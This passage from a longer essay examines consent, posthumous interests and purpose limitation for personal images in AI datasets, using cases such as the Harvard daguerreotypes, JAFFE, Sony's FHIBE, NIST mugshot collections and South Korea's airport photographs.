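The GDPR can still apply to a record even when there is a reliable death date for someone in it. If Jordan's party picture shows the child beside a grandmother who has since died, the picture is still personal data about the child.

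A picture of a dead person can also reveal something about living relatives. In a 2007 opinion, European regulators gave the example of a dead woman with haemophilia whose son also has it because he inherited the gene from her. A hospital photograph labelled with the mother's name and disease is therefore health information about the son if someone can identify him. Family likeness alone is a weaker case, since it reveals little about a relative that their own face doesn't already show. The test is whether the picture reveals something about an identifiable living person, so a curator needs to check captions and case notes as well as dates.

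Historical medical photographs can be harmful even if everyone in them has died and no relative is identifiable. Jaillant and Aske interviewed ten archivists, librarians and researchers who work with such material. They describe pictures of naked children taken for medical reasons. Once an archive has put these pictures online, anyone can copy them without the context, including people who seek them out for sexual purposes. They also searched the Wellcome Collection, a large British medical library, for the word "monstrosity". The results included photographs separated from the books they came from, and the keywords for one picture of conjoined twins included "monsters".

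Archives can lawfully publish many of these images with no restrictions. Some lock away whole collections instead, which also keeps out people who study the history of disability. The interviews come mostly from Britain and don't measure how often anyone misuses the pictures, but they do show that custodians see a duty of care where data protection law imposes none. (How archives handle requests to use their collections for AI is a separate matter.)

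### The Harvard daguerreotypes

In 1850 the Harvard biologist Louis Agassiz commissioned daguerreotypes, early photographs on metal plates, of seven enslaved people in South Carolina. WBUR's *Early photos of enslaved people in 1850 head home from Harvard* (2026) gives their names as Renty, his daughter Delia, Jack, Drana, Alfred, Fassena and Jem. They were photographed shirtless and from several angles, and could not refuse. Agassiz wanted the pictures for racist research, which defenders of slavery later used.

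Tamara Lanier, who says that Renty was her great-great-great-grandfather, sued Harvard in 2019 for the plates. Her lawyer said that Harvard had made money by licensing the images. Cultural Property News' *Lanier v. Harvard Settles* traces the case through the Massachusetts courts. A judge dismissed it in 2021 because photographs belong to the photographer and not to the person pictured. In 2022 the state's highest court also rejected Lanier's property claims but let her go ahead with a claim for emotional distress. As WBUR (2025) reported, the court wrote of Harvard's "complicity in the horrific actions surrounding the creation of the daguerreotypes".

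Lanier and Harvard settled in May 2025, before trial. By March 2026 Harvard had handed the plates to the International African American Museum in Charleston, where Lanier wanted them to go. Harvard says that it had long hoped to place them with another museum, and that it has not confirmed that Lanier is related to the people pictured.

The claim that survived concerned harm to Lanier, who is alive. The court did not hold that Renty or Delia still had rights in their pictures, and the settlement left undecided whether Harvard owed Lanier damages and whether she is a descendant. The case is therefore a poor precedent for removing a dead person's picture from a dataset.

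The Lanier case is better evidence of what descendants may want. The museum plans to exhibit photographs made from the plates, so the pictures will remain public. Lanier objected to Harvard's possession of the pictures and to how it used them, but she did not ask for them to be kept secret. A dataset curator who removed the names and history from such a picture would ignore what she fought over, and neither the GDPR nor the Common Rule would prevent this.

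### Whether the dead have interests

An older dispute about whether anything can harm the dead underlies the legal distinction between living and dead subjects. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we never exist at the same time as our own death. By this argument, using a photograph of dead people doesn't wrong them, because they can't feel exposed or lose a job over it.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that people can be harmed without ever feeling it. Someone whose friends secretly mock them for years has a worse life for it, even if they never find out. People also want things that depend on what happens after they die. A patient in 1920 might let a doctor photograph their disfigured face on the promise that only medical students will see the picture. The patient wants the doctor to keep that promise, even if the patient would never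 learn it was broken. On Feinberg's view, publishing the picture a century later harms the patient as they were when alive, not their remains.

The obvious objection is that there is no patient to harm at the time of publication, and if the harm happened in 1920, a later event seems to have caused an earlier one. Feinberg, drawing on George Pitcher, answered that publication only makes it true that the patient was relying on a promise that would be broken, without changing anything in the past. Philosophers still dispute whether that is a harm, and evidence about datasets could not settle the question.

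Another argument for protecting the dead doesn't depend on Feinberg being right. Living people may refuse to be photographed in hospital, or to give family albums to an archive, if they expect the pictures to be used without limits after they die. This is a good reason to keep promises made to them, but a weaker reason to protect people whose pictures a crawler collected, because nobody promised them anything. A fixed period of protection after death, like Estonia's, would at least give those people something to rely on.

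Historians can object that posthumous rights would let families suppress embarrassing evidence. Limiting protection to ten or twenty years after death would largely answer this objection, since it would hardly affect research on the 1930s. But it would not protect Renty and Delia, whose pictures are more than 170 years old, and the historians' objection would apply in full to any term long enough to cover them.

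The hardest objection to a consent rule is that the dead can't consent. The rule would either ban the use of their pictures or leave the decision to relatives, who may disagree, be unable to prove descent or not exist. Defenders of posthumous interests can reply that there are other ways to respect the dead. Without finding an heir, a custodian can keep a picture together with its history or refuse uses that the person would plainly have hated. The roughly 23,650 people in the yearbook dataset who are probably still alive could be asked for their consent, so these substitutes aren't needed for them.

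## What consent to be in a training dataset requires

A curator would need more than signatures to get valid consent from the surviving pupils in the yearbook dataset, because a signed form can meet some of the conditions that research ethics and the GDPR set for consent and fail others. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, and regulators accept that it is rarely workable for scraped pictures. But a controller that relies on consent has to be able to prove it, and can't switch to another ground later if the consent is found to be invalid.

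### The parts of valid consent

*Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Participants must know enough about the project to decide, understand what they are told, and be free from pressure. Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, made through a statement or other clear action, so silence isn't enough. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain what these terms mean in practice.

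For consent to be informed, people have to know who the controller is, what each use is for, what data it involves and that they can withdraw. If other organisations want to rely on the same consent, the request has to name them too. This requirement is hard to meet for a public dataset, because no curator can list everyone who will download it.

*Specific* consent is consent to a stated purpose, with a separate choice for each purpose. "Future research" is usually too vague. But researchers often can't foresee every use, and the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) let them ask for *broad consent* to a field of research, such as cancer medicine. They must then add safeguards, such as publishing details of each new project so that people can decide whether to stay in. Several controllers can sometimes share one broad consent.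 The alternative is *dynamic consent*, in which researchers ask people again before each project. By these standards, "AI research" is probably too wide a purpose, while "testing whether face detection works equally well on all skin tones" is probably narrow enough. The draft came out in April, with consultation until 25 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

People give consent *freely* if they can refuse without losing anything important. The EDPB doubts that employees can usually refuse their employer, and its research guidelines give convicted people, pupils and the unemployed as examples of people who may be in too weak a position to consent freely. But it depends on the circumstances. In one of the EDPB's examples, a film crew wants to record part of an office, and the employer offers an equivalent desk elsewhere to anyone who would rather not appear. The consent of the employees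 who agree to be filmed is then valid.

The person also has to be *competent* to decide. Article 4(11) doesn't include this requirement, but the EDPB tells researchers not to rely on consent from patients whose illness severely affects their capacity, and special rules apply to children.

Finally, consent has to be *revocable*. Under Article 7, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB's example of a breach is a music festival that takes consent with one click on a website but makes people telephone during office hours to withdraw it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful, but the controller must stop using the data, and must delete them unless it has another legal ground for keeping them.

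### Separate permissions for separate uses

Someone in a picture may agree to have it taken, published, studied by researchers, used by developers to train a model, or passed on by its holder, but agreeing to one of these does not imply agreeing to any other.

Another of the EDPB's examples is a school that asks pupils whether it may use their photographs in a printed student magazine. Pupils have a genuine choice as long as they lose nothing by refusing. A pupil who says yes has agreed to appear in print, for readers who mostly know the school. If the school later puts the magazine on its website, the photograph reaches a much larger audience, and a developer who copies it from there uses it for a purpose the pupil never considered.

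Datasets that document consent well can still lack permission for AI use or biometric processing. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) examines 27 datasets that researchers have used to test whether computer vision treats groups of people equally. Only four mention the subjects' consent. One of them, Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of households around the world, explains how its makers obtained consent. But AI was not the stated purpose, and nothing indicates that the people shown agreed to the processing of their biometric data.

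### The JAFFE faces in an art gallery

JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression) is a set of 213 pictures of ten women, made in 1996. One of its creators, Michael Lyons, recounts its history in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021). The women volunteered at Kyushu University's psychology department. They posed happiness, fear and other expressions in front of a half-reflecting pane and took the pictures themselves with a remote trigger. The researchers wanted to compare a mathematical model of vision with how people perceive expressions, and they used no machine learning. In 1997 a visiting computer scientist suggested training a neural network on the pictures. The team also shared them with other laboratories, and JAFFE became a standard test for software that classifies expressions.

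In an earlier article, *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Lyons writes that the women's consent depended on the dataset's terms of use. The terms allow non-commercial scientific research and limited reproduction in scholarly articles. They are broad enough to cover academic machine learning, although the women posed before the team planned to do any.

In September 2019 the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen showed more than a hundred of the pictures in *Training Humans*, an exhibition at the Fondazione Prada in Milan about how developers collect and label images of people. A related show followed in January 2020 at a Paris restaurant, as part of a fashion event. According to Lyons, Crawford and Paglen had not asked the women or the dataset's creators for permission.

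Visitors and press photographers took pictures of the display, and the pictures spread through social media and news sites. Getty Images offered one for sale that clearly showed the face of a woman who by then had a public career. She was "shocked and dismayed" when Lyons told her. Getty took the picture down after several days of emails and phone calls, but Lyons could not retrieve the rest.

The Fondazione Prada defended the exhibition as non-commercial scientific research, which is a stretch for a show that sold tickets and a catalogue. Crawford said that anyone who recognised a face in the exhibition could have it removed, but an offer of removal isn't consent, and women photographed in Japan in 1996 were unlikely to visit a gallery in Milan. The description of what the women agreed to comes from Lyons, who is a party to this dispute. Even so, researchers had been downloading the pictures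 for more than twenty years without, as far as Lyons knew, any serious abuse, and the trouble began when the pictures reached a new audience.

### Face scans for gift cards

In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors working for Google had been scanning people's faces in Atlanta, Los Angeles and on college campuses. Google wanted the 3D scans to train face recognition for its Pixel phones, and sought more people with dark skin because such systems had worked less well for them. Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019) summarises the allegations. Contractors offered $5 gift cards and had daily quotas. Managers encouraged them to approach homeless people and to describe the scan as a "selfie game". Students who took part didn't remember hearing Google's name. In Los Angeles, contractors were to tell homeless people that California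 law let them exchange the card for cash.

The participants did sign terms, but according to Fortune (2019), the right to use their faces was buried in the legal disclaimers, and many said later they hadn't known about it. Some workers for the recruitment firm Randstad said Google managers had picked out homeless people because they were unlikely to understand the terms or talk to the media.

Google suspended the programme and investigated. In a statement published by the television station WTSP, it said that the conduct had violated its training, scripts and policies on voluntary studies, and that it would do such work only on its own sites in future. Google thereby acknowledged serious problems with how contractors treated participants, but its statement doesn't establish who gave the instructions.

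If the reports are right, the consent was inadequate whatever the payment, because people weren't properly informed. People who think they are playing a game don't know why they are being scanned, and they can't know who will hold the scan if they have never heard the company's name. Payment raises a separate problem. The EDPB's research guidelines, which didn't apply in Atlanta, treat compensation for lost earnings as harmless, but warn that payment is more likely to undermine free choice if it makes up a significant part of someone's regular income. Five dollars is trivial to most phone buyers but can buy a day's food for someone living on the street. Offering fifty dollars would have been fairer pay but also a stronger inducement. A plain explanation, time to think and an easy way to say no would have helped.

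### When the child grows up

Suppose that in 2014, when the child at Jordan's party was six, the child's parents signed a form that let a laboratory train AI models on the picture. The child is now 18.

The EDPB's consent guidelines cover a similar case, children who use online services. Once children are old enough to consent for themselves, they can confirm, change or withdraw what their parents agreed to. The GDPR sets this age at 16 and lets countries lower it to 13. If the child does nothing, the parents' consent remains valid, but the controller must tell the child about the choice. A photograph collection isn't an online service for children, so national law may set a different age. Whatever the age, the right to withdraw belongs to the person shown.

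A laboratory needs a current address to tell an 18-year-old that a parent signed a consent form for them in 2014. Keeping an address for twelve years means holding more personal data about the child, but without it the child may never hear of the dataset. The curators of a public dataset also can't recall copies that others have made. A parent's consent is therefore easier to defend for a study that deletes the pictures when it ends than for permanent release.

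Andrews and colleagues recommend asking the child as well as the parents. A child too young to consent can still give *assent*, which is willing agreement after an explanation in suitable language. If the child refuses, Andrews and colleagues would leave the picture out even if the parents consent. This gives a nine-year-old a say, but it can't help with a baby or a four-year-old who doesn't know what a dataset is.

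### Whether an unharmed person has been wronged

Most people in training datasets never find out, and nothing identifiable happens to them as a result. Someone who thinks that consent is unnecessary in such cases could argue as follows:

1. Using a picture wrongs the person in it only if it makes that person worse off.
2. Training on a picture makes the person worse off only if somebody recognises them or the finished system is used to their disadvantage.
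3. For most people neither will happen, because their picture is one among millions and barely changes the model.
4. So training on their pictures doesn't wrong most people, and there is no need to ask them.

The third premise is a prediction, and the people who make it usually want the pictures. It is plausible for a small face in a crowd on a laboratory's private server, but much less so for a public dataset such as CommonPool. Nobody can predict which pictures will cause trouble, and Andrews and colleagues point out that researchers who collect data without consent will find it hard to learn what harm they do.

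The autonomy-based reply rejects the first premise. Research ethics has long treated respect for people's own decisions as a principle separate from avoiding harm. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives an example in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). A stranger lets himself into a house while the owner is out, naps in the bed on sheets he has brought along, and leaves without a trace. The owner loses nothing and never learns of it. Most people would still say that the stranger has wronged the owner, because it was up to the owner who could use the bed. On this view a person's face is theirs to decide about in the same way. (Unlike Feinberg's argument about the dead, this example is meant to work without any harm at all.)

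The autonomy argument depends on whether using a picture of someone's face without permission is enough like using their bed. People look at strangers in the street, remember their faces and learn from thousands of them what a smile looks like, all without asking. A defender of scraping can say that training is more like this than like trespass. An obvious reply is that a passer-by can't store a million faces and search them, but that reply relies on the risk of harm, which the autonomy argument was supposed not to need.

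The autonomy argument is most convincing when someone agreed to a picture on certain terms. The women in JAFFE did, so exhibiting their pictures would have broken an agreement even if nobody had recognised them. The argument is weaker for the woman who walked past the window at the party, because she made no agreement. If her face is blurred and the image is stored on a private server, her objection seems minor compared with useful research. She may still be wronged, but it would be odd to rule out the research for that reason.

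A participant's consent also can't excuse harm to other people. Andrews and colleagues discuss a study that trained software to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. The participants had given informed consent, but critics worried that the Chinese authorities could use such software to surveil Uyghurs. The participants had no authority to accept that risk for everyone else.

### Consent at the scale of a web dataset

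The American law professor Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that privacy law relies too heavily on individual consent. One reason is that people don't read or understand privacy notices. But Solove thinks that even careful, well-informed people couldn't manage their privacy this way, because too many organisations hold data about them. Harm also often comes from combining pieces of information that are harmless separately, so people may have no reason to object when asked for consent. For example, someone who agrees to pose for a face dataset can't know which tagged photo albums a later developer will compare it with.

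*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that most users pay little attention to consent notices and grow numb to them. Notices also can't cover new uses of data that a company already holds. In earlier interviews, Kyi found that practitioners facing this problem often turned to legal grounds other than consent.

Kyi and colleagues instead propose *consent assemblies*, modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland has used on abortion and same-sex marriage. An organiser would draw members at random from the affected population, matching its mix of gender, income, education and other traits. The members would hear from the company and other interested parties, discuss what they heard, and decide for everyone whether to consent and on what conditions. Training generative AI is one of the two uses they imagine.

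Nobody has yet shown that this design works for a dataset. The closest evidence Kyi and colleagues cite is a study in which participants negotiated over privacy preferences and reached agreement in 97.5 percent of the scenarios, usually within minutes. The study shows that people can compromise, but a web dataset would be a much harder case because its subjects live all over the world, and an organiser who doesn't know who they are can't draw a representative sample of them.

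An assembly also can't give the individual permission that the autonomy argument requires. If the wrong lies in using someone's face without that person's permission, a vote by strangers doesn't remove it, just as the neighbours couldn't have permitted the nap. Assemblies seem better suited to regulating risks that fall on whole groups, as with the Uyghur software, although a small minority could still lose the vote.

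One compromise is to combine individual consent with collective oversight. Andrews and colleagues suggest that people who have consented to join a dataset could be represented on a board that decides on its later uses. The board would know whom it represents, and anyone who disliked its decisions could withdraw from the dataset. Some communities claim a comparable say over archival recordings. Such a board works only for datasets whose curators asked people for consent.

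### What FHIBE achieved with consent

The most ambitious attempt so far to build such a dataset is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI published in *Nature* in 2025. It is for testing models, not training them. Developers run a finished model on its pictures to see whether the model works worse for some groups than for others.

Its main forerunner was Meta's Casual Conversations. The original version has 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five American cities, and its successor has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Both are based on consent. But they mostly show the head and shoulders of someone facing the camera indoors, so they can't be used to test software that has to recognise a person lying down or hugging a friend.

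Sony's FHIBE dataset has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony hired three data vendors, which recruited adults to send in up to ten pictures of themselves, including old ones. Everyone who was meant to be in a picture, including friends, had to sign a consent form that explained the public release and the processing of biometric data. Participants also had to pass a short English test, since the forms were in English. The team barred vendors from rewarding people for recruiting others, in case that led to pressure. An image generator painted over bystanders and number plates in about a tenth of the images, and a person checked the results.

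The vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that minimum. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony then removes their pictures and tries to replace them with similar ones.

Paying people also attracted fraud, since someone could be paid for sending in a photograph of a stranger who hadn't consented. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images for suspicious signs such as a landmark that didn't match the stated location. They then searched the web by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14, or 3.5 percent, whom they also removed. If the roughly 1,600 people they didn't check are similar, pictures of about 57 more could be found online. Some of those people will be honest participants who had posted their own photographs. Another 5,855 images, a fifth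 of all those submitted, had already failed because of problems with the consent or copyright forms.

FHIBE's vendors charged about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each. Only 10,318 of those were used in the dataset, so the price per usable image was about $30. Quality checks, legal advice and the data platform cost roughly another $450,000, which raised the cost per usable image to about $74, not counting the time of 25 staff who worked on the project for two to three years. Even at $10.75 each, replacing the estimated 3.2 billion CommonPool images that contain faces would cost about $34 billion. A training set probably wouldn't need many of FHIBE's detailed labels, and repeating the project should be cheaper. But costs would have to fall very far before consent-based collection could supply billions of images.

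FHIBE has been useful for testing AI models for bias. Across the models tested, people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry were more often in the groups with the best results. People over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often in those with the worst, though the pattern varied between models. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, gave a gender-neutral label to 69 percent of people who use "he" and 38 percent of those who use "she". When the researchers asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

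### Whether consent rules leave some groups badly served

Alice Xiang, who led the FHIBE project, described a conflict between privacy and fairness in an earlier law article, *Being "Seen" vs. "Mis-Seen"* (2022). People have reason to fear being seen by face recognition, which can track them, and being mis-seen, for instance by a car that fails to detect them or a border gate that confuses them with somebody else. Developers need pictures of many kinds of people to find and fix such errors. If the law makes these pictures hard to collect, datasets shrink, and the groups already rare in them may suffer most.

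FHIBE's vendors found some groups, such as older people, harder to recruit and offered them more money. The dataset has nobody under 18, so developers can't use it to test whether a model fails on children. When the team grouped people by the combination of pronoun, age, ancestry and skin tone, it got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, too few to draw many conclusions about most groups.

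Consent-based pictures are also less varied. Xiang and colleagues measured this using the *Vendi score*, which is calculated from the similarity of every pair of images in a collection and can be read as the number of distinct images. A hundred copies of one photograph would score 1, and a hundred photographs with nothing in common would score 100. The table compares datasets made with and without the subjects' consent. COCO, MIAP and FACET are older collections of photographs that researchers also use for fairness tests.

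| Dataset | Subjects' consent | From Africa | From high-income countries | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | Yes | 44.7% | 11.5% | 70 |
| Casual Conversations, original | Yes | 0% | 100% | 29 |
| Casual Conversations, successor | Yes | 0% | 7.7% | 42 |
| COCO | No | 3.0% | 89.1% | 86 |
| FACET | No | 2.8% | 54.0% | 94 |
| MIAP | No | 1.7% | 87.5% | 151 |

The datasets made without consent have more varied scenes and poses, and many models did better on FHIBE than on web pictures, probably because its subjects tend to stand in the middle of the frame. A developer who tested only on FHIBE might therefore overrate a model. But scraping hasn't produced a fair sample of the world's people either. It collects whatever is online, which in COCO and MIAP means mostly pictures from rich countries. FHIBE has a far larger share of Africans because Sony set out to recruit widely and paid for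 it. (The original Casual Conversations shows that consent doesn't guarantee this.)

Developers can sometimes reduce bias without collecting more pictures. The researchers tested three face recognition models that were less accurate for people who use "she", and traced the gap to more varied hairstyles. A developer could address that by making the software less sensitive to hair. In Atlanta, by contrast, Google's contractors went looking for more dark-skinned faces, and the project harmed the people it was supposed to benefit.

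Xiang's argument is much stronger for training than for testing. Testing a model on images of a few thousand well-chosen volunteers can reveal many of its failures, and a large company can afford to pay them. If developers trained a general image model only on images of people who had consented, they would at present have far fewer images to use. That could hurt minorities more than everyone else, depending on whom the developers recruit.

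### Synthetic faces

Developers can also generate pictures of people who don't exist and so have no privacy to lose, but the generators usually learn from photographs of real people. Many face generators learned from FFHQ, a set of portraits from Flickr whose subjects hadn't consented, although they can ask for removal if they find out. A developer who trains on such a generator's output still relies indirectly on those people. If the generator has memorised some of the portraits, it may also reproduce a real face. Even the FHIBE team used a model of this kind to paint over bystanders. It was a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose early versions learned from pictures in LAION-5B.

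A better way to make synthetic faces is to scan a few hundred volunteers in 3D and have graphics software combine and vary their features. Curators can realistically ask that many people for consent. However, the results may not match real life closely enough for a fairness test, and they will lack anyone whose features none of the volunteers had.

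## Using pictures and recordings collected for another purpose

In 1972 the Swedish model Lena Forsén posed for a *Playboy* centrefold. The following year, engineers at the University of Southern California needed a picture of a face to test their image-processing software, so they scanned the top of the centrefold, down to her bare shoulder. They gave the scan to other laboratories, and it became the standard test picture in the field. Forsén had agreed to appear in a magazine, but nobody asked her about this other use, and she didn't hear of it for years.

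In 2019 Forsén told *Wired* that she was proud of the picture, though she wished she had been better paid. But in *Losing Lena*, a documentary from the same year, she said she had retired from modelling long ago and it was time she retired from tech too. Critics had also complained for years that the picture made women feel unwelcome in engineering. In 2024 the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes many computing journals, told its members of a ban, starting on 1 April, on new manuscripts containing the picture, which remains in fifty years of published papers. The message, reported in 404 Media's *Scientific Journal Bans Images of ‘Lena,’ Researchers’ Favorite Centerfold*, cited Forsén's wishes and the IEEE's commitment to inclusion.

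### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. This rule is called *purpose limitation*. A new purpose can still be compatible with the old one. Unless the new use has the person's consent or a law that authorises it, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider five factors:

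- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they concern health, other specially protected matters or criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Suppose that in 2015 a hospital in the EU photographed the face of a patient with a rare skin disease. The patient agreed to let the hospital use the picture to teach medical students. A company now wants to use the hospital's whole teaching collection to train diagnostic software that it will sell to clinics.

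Both uses help clinicians recognise the disease, so they are linked. The link would be closer if the hospital wanted the software for its own doctors, because the company also aims to make money from a product.

The context makes the company's use of the picture harder to justify. Patients show doctors things they show nobody else, and they expect confidentiality in return. This patient knew that students would see the picture but had no reason to expect that it would be sold.

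The nature of the data counts against it even more, because the picture shows both a disease and a recognisable face.

When a company trains AI on a patient's picture, other patients may get a diagnosis sooner. The patient in the picture gains little, and somebody at the company could recognise them, or the collection could leak. Either harm may be unlikely, but the patient couldn't undo it.

Safeguards could change the answer. The hospital could crop the picture to the affected skin, remove the name and let the company train the software on the hospital's own computers, so that no copy leaves the hospital. If the disease is very rare, though, even the cropped picture might be traceable to one person in the region.

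The GDPR doesn't set how much weight each factor carries. A regulator would probably find selling the full-face picture incompatible with the original purpose, but could reasonably accept using the cropped picture on the hospital's own computers. Even then, the GDPR forbids most uses of health data unless a specific exception applies, and passing the compatibility test doesn't supply one. Because the hospital relied on consent to use the picture for teaching, the EDPB would also normally expect it to ask for consent again, unless another legal ground fits the new use better.

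### The allowance for research, statistics and archives

Under Article 5(1)(b), further use for scientific or historical research, statistics, or archiving in the public interest counts as compatible with the original purpose if the controller adopts the safeguards in Article 89. The controller then doesn't have to weigh the five factors. It must use no more data than it needs, and must use data that don't identify anyone if those are enough for the research. National law may also limit some individual rights, such as the right to object, where exercising them would seriously impair the research.

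The company might therefore call its project research. Under Recital 159, the term is broad and covers technological development and privately funded work, so a profit motive doesn't disqualify the project. But the EDPB's consent guidelines describe scientific research as a project that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field. A study with a protocol, ethics approval and published results could qualify, but routine improvements to a product already on sale probably would not.

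The company could also argue that training counts as statistics, since a model summarises patterns across thousands of patients. Under Recital 162, however, statistical results must not be used to support decisions about any particular person, and diagnostic software is made to support such decisions.

### Government photographs in American face recognition tests

In 2019 the researchers Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont used public documents and freedom-of-information requests to find out whose faces NIST uses to test face recognition software, and published the results in *Slate*. According to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*, the images showed visa applicants, people under arrest, airline passengers, people who had since died, and exploited children. The agencies that supplied the images had collected them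 for their own work, and the people shown had not consented to the tests.

NIST replied that it followed human subjects review and the applicable regulations when it used other agencies' data. It said the pictures of exploited children had never left the Department of Homeland Security, which wanted to find out whether face recognition could help its investigations.

The collections differ in size and in how tightly NIST controls them. The first row of the table comes from an interview with NIST's Craig Watson in Scientific American, *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*, the second from Keyes's essay in Real Life, *The Gardener's Vision of Data*, and the third from *Special Database 18* in Beautiful Public Data.

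| Collection | People shown | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images for the 2019 test of racial bias | People under arrest, visa and immigration applicants, travellers at the border | Over 18 million images of over 8 million people | NIST runs developers' software on its own machines and doesn't share the images |
| Multiple Encounter Dataset | People arrested more than once, all since dead | Several mugshots each of 380 people | Anyone could download it in 2019 |
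| Special Database 18 | People under arrest, including 175 minors | 3,248 mugshots of 1,573 people | Researchers on request, until NIST paused distribution in 2023 |

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that the visa photographs in the test showed applicants from more than 100 countries, including infants. Watson said the images went through legal, privacy and human-subject review before agencies shared them.

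American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's rule, but the Privacy Act of 1974 applies a compatibility test to federal agencies. An agency may disclose a record without consent for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The act generally protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it leaves out most people who apply for visas. The research rules on consent don't cover dead people.

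The mugshot collections show how much a picture's later use can differ from its original purpose. NIST told Jon Keegan, who writes Beautiful Public Data, that the FBI had supplied Special Database 18 in the 1990s for research on identifying mugshots and had confirmed that everyone in it was dead. One team later used it in a study that claimed to infer "criminal tendency" from people's faces. The publisher retracted the study because the researchers had not sought ethics approval. NIST stopped distributing the database after Keegan asked about the minors in it, two of whom were 12, and told recipients to delete their pictures. As far as NIST knew, nobody had told the families about the database.

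### South Korea's airport photographs

South Korea's justice ministry went further than NIST and gave private companies access to images of travellers' faces to train their software. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process* (2021) first reported this. About 120 million of the images showed foreigners, and companies used 100 million of these for training and 20 million for testing. Another 57.6 million showed South Koreans who had signed up for automated passport gates. No one asked the travellers for their consent. According to the Korean legal newspaper 한국법률일보, some of the foreigners had entered the country as early as August 2010, nine years before the project began.

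The ministry argued that it had collected the images to confirm travellers' identities, and that better software would serve the same purpose. But the existing gates compare one traveller with one passport photograph. The new system was to search the ministry's whole database for faces captured by cameras in the immigration hall, and to flag people who behaved unusually.

*Insights from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) describes how the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), decided the case in 2022. The PIPC treated the photographs as ordinary personal information and the features that software extracts from them as sensitive information. South Korean law allows the use of sensitive information only with consent or if another statute requires or permits it. The PIPC held that the Immigration Act permitted it,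 because the act lets officials collect biometric information at the border.

The PIPC then held that training the system fell within the original purpose, because the Immigration Act aims at safe border control and allows machines to carry out inspections. It also found that the companies were contractors working for the ministry, with no independent interest in the data. The ministry's main mistake was not disclosing who the contractors were or what they did. The PIPC fined it 1 million won, or about $700.

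Whether a use counts as a new purpose depends on how broadly the original purpose is described. If the ministry took the photographs to check that a traveller matched a passport, using them for software that follows people around the hall is a new purpose. If it took them for "safe border control", almost any use at an airport is covered. Lee and colleagues criticise the reliance on such broad legal authority and think such gaps are less likely under European law.

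South Korea has since moved to make re-use easier. According to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), parliament voted in August 2026 to let organisations develop AI with personal information that was lawfully collected for another purpose. They may do so if coded or anonymous data would not be good enough, or if the development is in the public interest. The PIPC will review such uses, and organisations will have to disclose them in their privacy policies. The change is not yet in force and takes effect six months after promulgation.

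### The HRT Transgender dataset

The people in the HRT Transgender dataset had at least chosen to publish their videos. Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, led by Karl Ricanek, extracted more than a million still frames from YouTube videos of 38 transgender people. Many people make such videos to show others what hormone replacement therapy (HRT) does over a year or more. Ricanek wanted face recognition to identify people even as their faces changed, and had publicly suggested that terrorists might take hormones to cross the US border unrecognised.

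Ricanek told journalists that the videos had Creative Commons licences, that his team had tried to contact their makers, and that it had shared only links and stopped doing so in 2014. Keyes and Austin, in *Feeling fixes* (2022), checked this account against about 90 of the team's emails, obtained under North Carolina's public records law. They found no videos with a Creative Commons licence. All those they could identify had YouTube's standard licence, which at the time prohibited re-use outside the platform. One member of the team had written in 2015 that it lacked the subjects' written permission. The emails showed that the team had kept distributing the dataset for years after 2014. In April 2021 the complete video files were still online, without a password.

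The university had not considered the project eligible for ethics review. Sixteen researchers from 15 institutions in seven countries had asked for the dataset, and the team had approved every request. Some of the researchers passed it on. The researchers who answered Keyes and Austin said Ricanek had never asked them to delete their copies.

The audit found no legal basis for any of this beyond the videos being on YouTube. The laboratory took down its page about the dataset after bad press in 2017, and Keyes and Austin don't report any penalty. They disclose that they come to the case as critics and as trans people, but their main findings rest on the team's emails and on links they followed themselves.

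### The I-MED scans

I-MED is Australia's largest network of medical imaging clinics. Between April 2020 and January 2022, it gave scans and reports from just under 30 million patient studies to Annalise.ai, a company it had set up with the AI developer Harrison.ai. A study is one imaging session and can include several images. The images included X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent.

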